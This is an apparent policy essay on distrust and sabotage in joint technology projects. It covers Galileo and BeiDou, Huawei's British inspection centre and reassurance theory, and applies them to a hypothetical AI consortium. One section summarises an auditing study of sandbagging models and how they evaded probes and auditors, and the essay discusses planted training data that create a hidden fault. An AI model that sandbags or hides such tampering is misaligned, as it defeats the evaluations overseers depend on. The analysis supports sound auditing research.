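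China also had no legal duty to move its signal to other frequencies, because the signal would not stop Galileo from working. Under the 2003 agreement, the two sides were to exchange information about the frequencies they planned to use and settle any disputes by "friendly consultations". In January 2011, SpaceNews reported, the European Commission called the overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU" and admitted that more than two years of talks had achieved nothing.

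In September 2012 the two sides agreed to take the matter to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that regulates satellite frequencies, and to meet in Paris that December. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the agency had no mandate to resolve such a dispute and could only offer a place to talk. Officials doubted that much could still be changed, since China had 11 navigation satellites in orbit and Europe had two.

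It is unclear whether that meeting or any later one produced a settlement. Earlier in 2012, Karl Bergquist, who handled ESA's relations with China, had said of the dispute that "no one talks about it any more".

### What the choice of frequency revealed about China

Several Western analysts suspected that China had chosen the frequencies out of revenge. Eric Hagt of the World Security Institute, an American think tank, asked in 2009 whether this was "payback for being booted out of Galileo". Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, called the choice a calculated response to a slight.

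The dates make it less likely that revenge was the whole explanation. Chinese officials had raised the possibility of an overlap by June 2006, when the ministers were only beginning to debate China's role. Several European officials then thought China was using the threat to bargain for access to the PRS. China may also have expected a refusal and prepared for it.

There were also more ordinary reasons for the overlap. Navigation systems share a limited part of the radio spectrum, and with four global systems planned, it was hard for any of them to avoid the others' military signals. An overlap also makes an opponent reluctant to jam, which helps a country that expects jamming. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that if the frequency had "unique military advantages, we are not going to trade". Europe had itself considered overlapping the signals of its ally,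 the United States.

Either a hostile partner or a cautious one might well have chosen those frequencies. Europe was entitled to worry about the military consequences, which were the same in either case, but it could not conclude from the overlap that it had been right about China's intentions from the start.

### Britain, excluded without suspicion

Britain's treatment after it voted to leave the EU shows how exclusion works when distrust is not the main reason for it. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo*, the Commission proposed in 2018 that Britain become a non-voting observer in the EU's space agencies. Britain could negotiate access to the PRS but would have no part in generating or encrypting the signal. British companies could not help design security-related parts, although a British subsidiary of the Canadian firm CGI was developing the PRS's encryption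 at the time.

The EU mainly argued that a non-member could not have the same benefits as a member, and that Galileo should not depend on an outside country for its most sensitive parts. Such a rule applies to friends and rivals alike, so nobody has to explain why a particular country is under suspicion. The British government still rejected the offer and looked into building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, when its whole space budget was £370 million. ESA's director of satellite navigation warned that excluding Britain could delay Galileo.

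The Centre for European Reform also pointed to a commercial motive. If British companies could not bid for contracts, EU companies could win them instead. An excluded country can't disprove the claim that it might one day be unreliable, so members who simply want its share of the work can use that claim as cover.

### Whether exclusion created the competitor

The main objection to exclusion is that it turns a partner into an independent competitor. A country inside a joint project has reasons to want it to succeed, and the other members can see part of what that country is doing. Once excluded, it has a strong incentive to build its own version where the others can't see the work.

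Some people who followed the Galileo dispute thought this had happened. Hagt said that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". By late 2012, BeiDou had been in initial operation for almost a year and was about to cover much of the Asia-Pacific region, while Galileo was still launching its test satellites. Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company in Europe, summed up the partnership as "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". The damage also spread beyond satellites. A Commission official acknowledged that Chinese participation had fallen in all areas of EU research, although he thought it was recovering.

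Supporters of exclusion can reply that China would have built a competing system anyway. A Chinese government white paper made an independent navigation system a priority in 2000, three years before China joined Galileo. The first BeiDou satellites were already in orbit when China and Europe signed their agreement, which mentions BeiDou by name in its opening lines. China announced its global system while still a member of the Joint Undertaking. Shen said that China had "no big need" to join Galileo and that Europe had made it realise this. His remark supports both sides, since it implies that China could have managed alone from the start but might not have tried so hard if Europe had treated it as an equal.

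Exclusion may have pushed China to open BeiDou to civilians. According to Matias, analysts had expected BeiDou-2 to be purely military, which would have explained why China was also investing in Galileo. In November 2006, five months after European officials described their consensus against a Chinese seat, China's state news agency announced that BeiDou would offer civilians an open service from 2008. Galileo now had a rival for the Chinese customers Europe had hoped to win through the partnership. The timing fits this explanation, but China may have been planning a civilian service for years.

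Keeping China off a governing board also did little to stop it from buying technology. By June 2006 it had ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks, which are essential to satellite navigation, from Temex, a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. Switzerland approved the export. The clocks were about three times less accurate than Galileo's, and Temex could not sell China its best design because ESA owned it. But the company's chief executive expected Chinese scientists to match its ordinary clocks within three or four years. Owning the best design protected Europe for a while, and Europe could have kept that protection even with China on the board.

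If China was going to build BeiDou anyway, the objection to excluding it from Galileo is weaker, but so is one of the arguments for exclusion, because keeping China out could at most delay its army from getting accurate satellite navigation. Exclusion could still protect Galileo itself. China had no part in designing the PRS and no vote on who could use it, so Europe never had to wonder whether a Chinese engineer had left a weakness in the signal its armed forces would rely on. Exclusion is therefore much easier to justify as a way to prevent tampering than as a way to keep a capable rival from having the technology.

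An AI consortium that kept China out would be in a similar position, since Chinese companies already build advanced models. Keeping Chinese staff away from its training data and weights would gain the consortium time but would not stop China from developing AI.

How long exclusion delays a rival depends on when it happens. Suppose a rival needs four years to build a technology alone and two years as a full member. Refusing it entry at the start delays it by two years. If the others admit it for a year and then shut it out, it might need three years, so they delay it by only one and offend it as well. Europe took the second course with China in Galileo. With an AI model, the difference between early and late exclusion could be greater, because a member that leaves with the weights can run the model the next day. A consortium that guarantees its members forking rights, which let them leave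 with a copy, has given up most of that delay in advance.

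## The case for inspection: what testing can and cannot rule out

Europe kept China away from the sensitive parts of Galileo. Britain instead let the Chinese company Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, supply its telephone and broadband networks, but had experts search the equipment for anything that could harm the country.

Supporters of inspection argue that excluding a partner loses its contribution, even though most excluded partners may well be honest. Inspection keeps that contribution and produces evidence that both sides can examine, which a denial does not. It can also make a large difference to a member close to its leaving threshold, as Member A was. If the tests in that example had covered 80% of possible sabotage instead of half, a clean record would have cut the suspicion to 3.1%, and A would have stayed. Supporters would therefore spend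 money on tests for kinds of sabotage not yet tested for, and very little on repeating old tests.

### An inspection centre that the suspect owned

Huawei became important in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of the network run by BT, the country's former telephone monopoly. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed on a way to manage the risk, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, near Oxford.

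Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. But the centre's first duty was to satisfy GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Its managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei.

A government review in 2013 concluded that having the inspectors work inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to its products, code and engineers. The review also recommended closer supervision, so in 2014 the government created the Oversight Board. A GCHQ executive chaired it and a Huawei executive was his deputy. The other members came from Huawei, government departments and two British telecoms companies. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre,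 and they found no major concerns.

In its first two verdicts, in 2015 and in its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. Its *2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, lowered this to "only limited assurance". The board attributed the change to problems the inspections had exposed. The inspectors now knew more about how Huawei made its equipment, but the equipment had not necessarily become worse.

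### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the assurance was limited. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run. The inspectors in Banbury read the source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To know that the two matched, the inspectors had to build the product from the source code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's binary.

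Inspectors at the British centre that reviewed Huawei's code could not reproduce the company's software from its source code at any useful scale. Huawei's build process was very disorderly, with old tools that could produce different results from the same code and build machines that still held files left over from earlier jobs. By the end of 2018 the centre could repeat the build of only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could install that version. The oversight board therefore could not be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in the networks. A saboteur could in principle have shown them clean code and shipped something else.

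Many of the other defects were elementary. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies, but some of its code still appeared open to ten publicly known attacks, a few dating back to 2006. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

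Huawei's own rules required its programmers to use safe versions of certain memory-handling functions. The inspectors found lines of code that gave an unsafe function the safe one's name, so that a program would appear to follow the rule while breaking it. The board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed the inspections, blamed the defects on poor engineering. It said in 2019, and again a year later, that it did not believe they were the result of interference by the Chinese state. Anyone who already suspected Huawei of working for Chinese intelligence could still have taken the concealment as confirmation.

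That judgement does not prove that Huawei was innocent. A deliberate weakness can look like a careless one, and it would hardly stand out among several hundred careless ones. If an honest Huawei would have produced a given flaw about as often as a hostile one, finding that flaw is little evidence either way. Bad engineering therefore makes sabotage easier to hide, and it also leaves an innocent partner without a clean record to offer in its defence.

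Better engineering would make an honest consortium less likely to face an accusation of sabotage, but any fault that did appear would be more suspicious. Suppose it cut the chance of a fault in an honest project from 30% to 10% and left the chance in a sabotaged project at 90%. A fault would then raise suspicion from 5% to 32%, rather than to 13.6%, because there would be fewer innocent explanations for it.

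### How far inspection changed Huawei

GCHQ first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of the code and tools that went into its products. In 2016 the centre reported many of the remaining problems, and Huawei rejected the findings. Huawei later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board described this as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

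Progress after that was uneven. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* records that the inspectors had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds, but only as a special project, not as a routine result of Huawei's process. In 2019 they also found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei introduced another major flaw when it fixed them.

Huawei had repaired every fault the centre reported during 2020 by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" in product quality. Ten years of inspection had not stopped Huawei from introducing new faults, although the inspectors could get almost any individual fault repaired.

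The repairs still mattered. The NCSC could give limited assurance because British experts understood the defects fairly well and could, if necessary, tell Huawei how to fix them. They would have known much less about equipment from a supplier that nobody had inspected.

### Why Britain banned the equipment anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to accept some risk from "high risk" suppliers such as Huawei. It barred them from the core of the 5G mobile network and limited them to 35% of the outer part, which connects phones to masts. On 14 July it reversed the decision. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and required them to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*).

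The government pointed to new American sanctions and did not claim that the inspectors had found sabotage in those six months. On 15 May the United States had barred chip makers anywhere from supplying Huawei with Huawei-designed chips made using American technology, unless they had a licence.

In its published analysis, the NCSC gave two reasons why this undermined inspection. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was also under sanctions, so Huawei might be unable to send it the affected equipment and designs. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other chips, or have new chips made with untested tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in such equipment.

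The first problem was fixed on 1 November 2020, when the centre moved into a separate company that was not under sanctions. The NCSC had been working on this move before the ban, so the second problem must have mattered more, unless the decision was mainly political.

Many people thought the UK's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment was political. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and from many Conservative members of parliament. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a think-tank commentary, said the pandemic and events in Hong Kong had made condemnation of China mainstream in Britain. But the government said its experts had warned in January that further sanctions could change their assessment, though that account comes from the press release announcing the ban. The political and technical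 explanations overlap, because the NCSC expected Washington to keep tightening the sanctions until they worked, which made American pressure part of its technical case.

Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, put the cost of the reversal at up to £2 billion and the delay at up to three years. A country that relies on inspection has to pay for removal later if it loses the ability to inspect, and here a third country took that ability away. An AI consortium could be just as exposed if it depended on one state's chips and that state's export rules stopped the consortium's auditors from examining the machines.

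### Searching a finished model for something hidden

The inspectors in Banbury could read source code that people had written. AI models are harder to inspect because their weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote. To measure how well auditors cope with this, researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in some models and ask a team to find it without telling them which models have it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such an exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do by performing badly on tests. This resembles the dispute between Members A and B, where the model missed one kind of flaw in one country's software.

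A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. The other three were innocent, but the red team could give them harmless quirks that might look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier blind audits had not let the red team design innocent models to test for false accusations. A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It received the test results and, for comparison, a weaker model it knew to be innocent.

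To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. The teams played a trial round with easier models, then a two-phase main exercise that used the same five models throughout.

| Round | Time allowed | What the auditors could do | Result |
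|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 person-hours | Read the models' answers and try different prompts | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Main exercise, phase one | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Main exercise, phase two | 80 person-hours | Train the models further, on up to 16 worked examples from a test | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

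In phase one the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average, so the auditors did worse than chance in both phases. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found their results hard to interpret and trust. In a consortium, even a correct test result won't settle a dispute if the accused can reasonably doubt it.

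In phase two, training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored every sandbagger's full performance. The same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Similarly, retraining without the 400 examples didn't show whether anyone had planted them.

Ten models and one blue team are too few to give a reliable success rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. They built the sandbaggers from a single base model, using a method that may have made the behaviour easier to remove than it would be elsewhere. But the red team trained the behaviour in directly, much as a malicious developer would, which is the case a consortium worries about. Both auditors and saboteurs may have better tools by now. Theorists have also shown that some hidden behaviour can escape testing.

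The auditors in this exercise had only the finished models and some test results. A consortium can give its own auditors much more, because it controls the training from the start. The NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace every binary back to the code in it and to the person who wrote that code. A consortium could likewise record who supplied each batch of data, who approved it and which checkpoints came after it. Those records would narrow the list of suspects, though they would not reveal anyone's motives. They would be much harder for a member to doctor if every member held a copy.

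### Inspection can expose secrets

More access allows better tests, but it also reveals more about the partner. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements to limit weapons. Monitoring thorough enough to show that each side is keeping its word may also show an enemy where a state is weak. If no level of monitoring can reassure one side without endangering the other, there will be no agreement, even though both would save money by having one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

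Their argument is about arms, but members of an AI consortium would face the same trade-off. To investigate the 400 examples, Member A would want to search the contractor's servers, which may hold other clients' data and perhaps work for Member B's armed forces. Member A would also take a risk, because anyone checking whether the model still misses flaws in the grid software would need a copy of that software, and the results would list the weak points in A's electricity supply. Treaties that let one state request an inspection of another have the same problem.

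The centre in Banbury was a compromise between access and secrecy. British security teams approved the building, as did Huawei's headquarters, which needed assurance that its source code would be safe there. Britain also took a risk, because the Huawei-owned building contained working replicas of British operators' networks. The centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, it withheld the details of one flaw from Huawei for a while, because the flaw was nationally significant and British operators needed time to protect themselves.

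The arrangement lasted because Huawei wanted British customers and the secrets at stake were mostly commercial. Two rival states would find it harder to agree on a similar one. They might accept a neutral site where inspectors vetted by both sides could report only an agreed list of findings, but the tests couldn't rule out anything left off the list. Some useful tests are also intrusive. The most effective technique in the sandbagging exercise required further training of the model, so auditors need either the weights or an owner willing to run the training for them. If the owner is the suspect, the auditors have to trust it to run the training honestly.

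### What incomplete tests can still do

Inspectors can accept all this and still argue that a test is useful even if it misses some sabotage. In the earlier example, a single test catches 40% of saboteurs. If a saboteur doesn't know whether the test can detect its method, sabotage is worthwhile on average only if the gain from success is more than two-thirds of the loss from being caught. That may be enough to deter a state that would lose its place in a valuable project if caught.

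A well-informed saboteur would choose a method that no test can detect. Suppose the tests deter every saboteur who would have used a detectable method, but none of the others. The share of saboteurs among partners falls from 5% to 2.5%. But those who remain would pass every test, so a clean record would no longer be evidence of innocence. After a fault, Member A's suspicion would stand at 7.1%, almost the same as the original 7.3%, and A would still leave. The tests would have prevented a lot of sabotage but done little to help an innocent partner under suspicion.

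Tests could do more for that partner by limiting the damage a saboteur could do. Undetectable methods are likely to need more skill and time, and a saboteur who has to stay hidden may have to settle for less harm. If the tests ruled out the most destructive methods and cut Member A's possible loss from $47 billion to less than $38 billion, its threshold would rise above 7.3%, and A would stay despite its doubts. Inspectors should therefore look first for the most harmful kinds of sabotage, even if other kinds are more likely.

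Tests also deter sabotage better when the partner can't predict them, because a partner that can influence which products are tested knows which ones won't be. The Oversight Board called it "vital" that the NCSC alone decide which products the centre examined, and complained in 2021 that a contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice.

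## The case for reassurance: costly signals of good intent

A partner can try to show that it means well by doing something that a state with bad intentions would avoid. Such an act, called a costly signal, can still reassure the other side when inspectors can learn nothing more by testing for traces of what the partner has done.

A signal that deters only one saboteur in five could be enough to keep Member A in the project. After the clean tests, Member A put the probability of sabotage at 7.3%, slightly above the 6% threshold at which it would leave. Suppose Member B now offers to do something that every honest partner would do but only 80% of saboteurs would. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers Member A's estimate to 5.9%, so it stays.

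Supporters also like reassurance because it gives an innocent partner an option besides denying the charge or revealing its secrets to inspectors.

### Why the first step has to be the right size

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when reassurance can succeed. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models two states that don't know each other's intentions, and he developed the idea in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference. Each state knows its own type but has only an estimate, *t*, of the probability that the other is trustworthy.

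The two states interact in two stages. In each stage they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, and they see the result of the first before the second begins. The stages have the same structure, but the stakes in the first are *α* times those in the second. If *α* is 0.2, for example, the first stage is a trial run with a fifth of the later stakes.

Cooperating is risky for trustworthy and untrustworthy states alike, because the other side may defect, and either type loses the same amount if it does. But an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up its chance to exploit the other side. A trustworthy state is therefore more willing to take the risk, and Kydd's central result is that reassurance depends on this difference in willingness.

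If the first stage is too small, an untrustworthy state will cooperate to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake. If the first stage is too large, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. Between these extremes, trustworthy states cooperate in the first stage and untrustworthy ones defect, so each state reveals its type. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. The two states cooperate in the second stage only if both cooperated in the first.

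An experiment by Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, provides a convenient set of payoffs. In the second stage, players earned these amounts:

| What happens | Trustworthy player earns | Untrustworthy player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player exploits its partner | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The partner exploits the player | $0 | $0 |

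With these payoffs, and *t* below one half, the types separate if

2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

The lower limit keeps the untrustworthy player from pretending. Pretending costs it *α* × $0.33 in the first stage, whatever its partner does. In return, it has a probability *t* of meeting a trustworthy partner that it can exploit in the second stage for an extra $0.67. Pretending doesn't pay if *α* is at least 2*t*.

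The upper limit keeps the trustworthy player willing to cooperate. Cooperating costs it an expected *α* × (1 − 2*t*) × $0.33 in the first stage, and gives it a probability *t* of earning an extra $0.67 in the second. If *t* is one half or more, cooperating has no expected cost in the first stage, so there is no upper limit.

When each player has a one-third chance of being trustworthy, the first stage must be between two-thirds and twice the size of the second. The next table shows a player's expected earnings over both stages, assuming that its partner follows the separating pattern and takes first-stage cooperation as proof of good faith.

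| Size of first stage (*α*) | Trustworthy player: cooperates / defects first | Untrustworthy player: cooperates / defects first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.62 / $0.42 | $0.60 / $0.44 | The untrustworthy player pretends |
| 1 | $0.89 / $0.78 | $0.78 / $0.89 | The types separate |
| 3 | $1.56 / $1.67 | $1.22 / $2.00 | Neither type cooperates |

A suitable first stage exists as long as there is any trust at all. Kydd concluded that two states that really want security can always find a way to reassure each other. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, tiny doubts prevented all cooperation, but this doesn't contradict Kydd's conclusion because, as Yoder and Haynes point out, the countries in that model could only talk.

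But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. If *t* is 10%, the first stage must be between 20% and 25% of the size of the second. Governments can rarely measure the value of a concession that precisely, and each may measure it differently.

Cooperation can also be uninformative when trust is high. If the first stage is small, trustworthy and untrustworthy states both cooperate, because an untrustworthy state can expect a bigger prize later. Several years of good behaviour over minor matters would then be almost no guide to what a partner will do when the consortium finishes its most powerful model.

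### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his model to the end of the Cold War. In 1981 President Reagan said that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. In May 1988 he said in Red Square that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire.

Kydd identifies the first important costly signal as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which both countries gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, then withdrew his army from Afghanistan, announced large troop cuts at the United Nations and let the communist states of Eastern Europe go their own way. A leader who planned to expand would have wanted to keep the missiles, the troops and the allies. The concessions also grew over time, as the model would suggest, since losing one class of missile mattered much less than losing Eastern Europe.

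Another explanation for the concessions is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. If so, an expansionist leader with the same budget might have made many of them to gain time for a recovery, and they are much weaker evidence of what Gorbachev wanted. Lack of money explains the arms cuts better than it explains letting go of Eastern Europe, because a leader who was only pausing would hardly have given up allies he had little hope of getting back. Still, Gorbachev may have been both sincere and short of money, and it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each mattered.

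The same doubt would arise in a consortium. A member that accepts harsh conditions because it can't afford to build the technology alone has shown that it needs the project. It may also be honest, but a saboteur that needed access would accept the same conditions.

### What happened when people played the game

A historical case that fits the model is weak evidence for it, because the model can fit almost any course of events with the right assumptions. Yoder and Haynes therefore tested it in a laboratory at Purdue University. The 18 sessions involved 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, and produced 8,046 observations.

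The computer paired the players at random and showed each one their own type and the chance that a partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also said how confident they were in the guess. Then they played the second round.

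The players responded to the stakes largely as Kydd had predicted. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's stakes were middling. Cooperation was also a better signal of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest. Assuming half of all players were trustworthy, the average of the three trust levels, a cooperative move multiplied the odds that a player was trustworthy by less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and by more than five at the highest.

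But the effects were much smaller than the model predicted. Every pair of trustworthy players should have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Across all trust levels, the highest cooperation rate for any size of first round was just over 40%. Even with high trust, the rate never exceeded 54%. With low trust, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate at medium stakes, where reassurance should have worked best.

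Many players were too cautious for their own good. Trustworthy players defected 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating first would have served them better, given how the others actually behaved. In one high-trust condition, defecting lowered their expected earnings from 91 cents to 65. Seeing a partner cooperate raised the cautious players' trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. The cautious players guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

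Yoder and Haynes conclude that costly signals reduce distrust without removing it, and that assuming the worst is a habit of some people more than a rational response to uncertainty. In Kydd's own model, low trust also narrows the range of workable stakes, so the weaker results at low trust don't refute his logic, but they do undercut his claim that initial mistrust needn't matter. Government officials might reason better than students, but they also answer to voters and colleagues who may not. A consortium member also has several partners to reassure. If each of three partners independently had a 70% chance of accepting a signal, all three would accept it only about a third of the time.

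*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its model, normal players offer costly reassurance only after they have privately seen something alarming. When the cost is in an intermediate range, ill-meaning players imitate them often enough that the other side is close to disbelieving the offer. A small chance that the exchange leaks can also lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict. Member B would be making its offer just after a fault, when a saboteur would also have strong reason to make one.

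### Signals sent at home

Kydd's first step is risky because its value depends on what the other side does. A state that cuts its arms is worse off if its rival doesn't, while changing domestic policy usually carries less of this risk. For this reason, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue in a recent article that domestic choices are often better than arms reductions for building trust between rivals (summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*).

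Their model adds one quantity to the usual game. Let *β* be the share of a choice's payoff that depends only on the state's own preferences. The rest depends on how its counterpart responds. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A well-meaning state loses *k* if the other cheats it and gets *L* from cheating the other. Even if it is certain that the other will cheat, it will still cooperate when

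*β* > *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*)

In the main example, *k* is 0.9 and *L* is −0.1, so *β* must exceed 0.45. If both states have choices that meet this condition, they can start building trust even when they have almost none. The first step can also be any size, because a well-meaning state risks little on its rival's response.

The model implies a different account of how trust began to grow under Gorbachev, in which domestic reforms created some of the trust that made the INF Treaty possible. A year before the treaty, Gorbachev released Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Greater freedom of speech and economic reform followed. Soviet leaders wanted these changes mainly for their own reasons, such as reducing corruption and making the economy more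 efficient, so they had little to lose if the West failed to respond.

Even an illiberal domestic policy can reassure a foreign government. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials feared that its leader, Park Chung-hee, might be a communist agent. His crackdown on communists helped to persuade them otherwise. They cared about whether his choices at home fit the foreign policy they wanted from him.

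That link between domestic and foreign policy is weaker for covert tampering. A government can free its dissidents and still let an intelligence agency plant bad data in a shared model. A more relevant signal would be a law protecting employees and contractors who report tampering to the consortium. An innocent government could pass it without worrying much about how its partners responded, while a guilty one would risk exposure by its own staff. But the law would not reassure partners if the government could still punish informants.

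### Would a saboteur find it costly?

In Kydd's game, everyone can see who defected in the first stage, but covert tampering is a defection that looks like cooperation. A saboteur can make a generous public gesture and keep tampering, so a gesture is informative only if it makes tampering harder or more expensive.

Even a sincere gesture can't settle who planted the 400 examples, because Member B's government may have done it and since changed its mind.

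#### Assets held as security

Member B could deposit money or other assets that it would lose if it sabotaged the project. But if the other members had to prove sabotage before taking the deposit, a saboteur with an undetectable method would risk no more by making the offer than an honest partner would.

The members could instead agree that Member B loses the deposit after any serious fault in its contribution, whatever the cause. In the earlier example, a fault appears in 90% of sabotaged projects and 30% of honest ones, so a saboteur's expected loss is three times an honest member's. Suppose an honest member gains $3 billion from the project. It would accept any deposit below $10 billion, because a 30% chance of losing that deposit is an expected loss of less than $3 billion. A deposit just below that limit would deter a saboteur that stood to gain less than about $9 billion.

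A deposit can therefore separate saboteurs from honest members only if the saboteurs have less than three times as much to gain. The ability to disable a rival's power grid in a war may be worth far more than that to a state. Honest members would also lose their deposits in 30% of projects through no fault of their own, and the other members would have a reason to find faults unless the money went to someone outside the consortium.

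#### Supervision of a member's own staff

Member B could let its partners watch its engineers, approve their changes to the code and restrict what they carry in and out. This would hinder a saboteur that relied on those engineers much more than one that worked through a data contractor at home, as in the case of the 400 examples, or one that had already finished.

An honest state may also refuse supervision, because its engineers may know about secret national programmes and supervisors could study their weaknesses to recruit them as spies. Supervision is more convincing when all members accept it from the first day, for everyone in the chain that supplies data. Even if every saboteur accepted supervision, so that accepting it was no evidence of good intent, it could still raise Member A's leaving threshold by limiting the possible damage, as good tests can.

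#### Use of the model by a member's own government

Member B could run its ministries on the joint model. Since nobody wants to depend on a machine they have secretly broken, this would be evidence that B had not made the model unreliable for everybody or left an opening any hacker could find. It looks at first like the best of the three signals, but it covers only these kinds of tampering.

Using the model oneself fails as a signal of good intent when the fault harms only others, such as the gap in the model's checks on Member A's grid software. Member B's government could safely use that model every day for its own software and point to this as proof of its confidence. A saboteur could also protect itself, since it would know where the fault was, by double-checking the model's work in that area or quietly using a checkpoint from before the tampering.

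The signal would be more convincing if Member B faced the same risk as Member A. If B's own electricity companies used the same grid software and relied on the same copy of the model to check it, the hidden fault would endanger B as well. But B would have to change its grid to make the offer, and A would need proof that B depended on the model and had no second check. To provide that proof, B would have to open some of its most sensitive systems to a foreign government.

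### Several signals together

Supporters of reassurance can reply that a saboteur would have to get past all of these obstacles, and a plan that gets past one may fail at another. A deposit makes frequent faults expensive, supervision makes it harder to use staff for sabotage, and shared exposure makes it dangerous to attack a partner's weak points.

Suppose every honest partner would accept each of three conditions, but only 90% of saboteurs would accept any given one. If a partner accepted one condition, Member A's suspicion would fall from 7.3% to 6.6%, and Member A would still leave. If saboteurs' decisions on the three conditions were independent, only 73% of saboteurs would accept all three. A partner who accepted all three would therefore lower Member A's suspicion to 5.4%, and Member A would stay.

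The conditions may all miss the same saboteurs, though, as tests can. If the same 90% of saboteurs can accept all three, perhaps because they tamper through contractors whom none of the conditions affects, suspicion remains at 6.6%. One condition that covered the contractors would then reduce suspicion more than several that all restrict the engineers on site.

Longer lists also drive away more honest partners. Suppose 90% of honest partners and 60% of saboteurs would accept a demanding package. Acceptance would lower Member A's suspicion to 5%, but refusal would raise it to 24%. Nine in ten honest partners would keep their place in the project, but the tenth, which might have refused because of constitutional limits or military secrets, would look much guiltier than before.

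The members can avoid some of this harm by agreeing on the conditions before the project starts. A state that can't accept them can negotiate an alternative or stay out before anyone has accused it. A saboteur would also have to accept the conditions before it knew whether its method would work.

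## The case for an independent investigator: the OPCW's attribution team

When Member A accuses Member B of sabotage, the other members have reason to doubt the charge, because Member A is a rival that may gain from it and may refuse to show its best evidence. Supporters of an independent investigator would have it assess the accusation instead of leaving that to either side. The investigator could examine Member A's intercept and the logs of Member B's contractor in confidence and report its conclusions to all the members, so neither government would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

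Supporters also want the investigator to be in place before a dispute begins, with a mandate, trained staff and laboratories. A member already under suspicion has every reason to argue about who should investigate and what they may look at.

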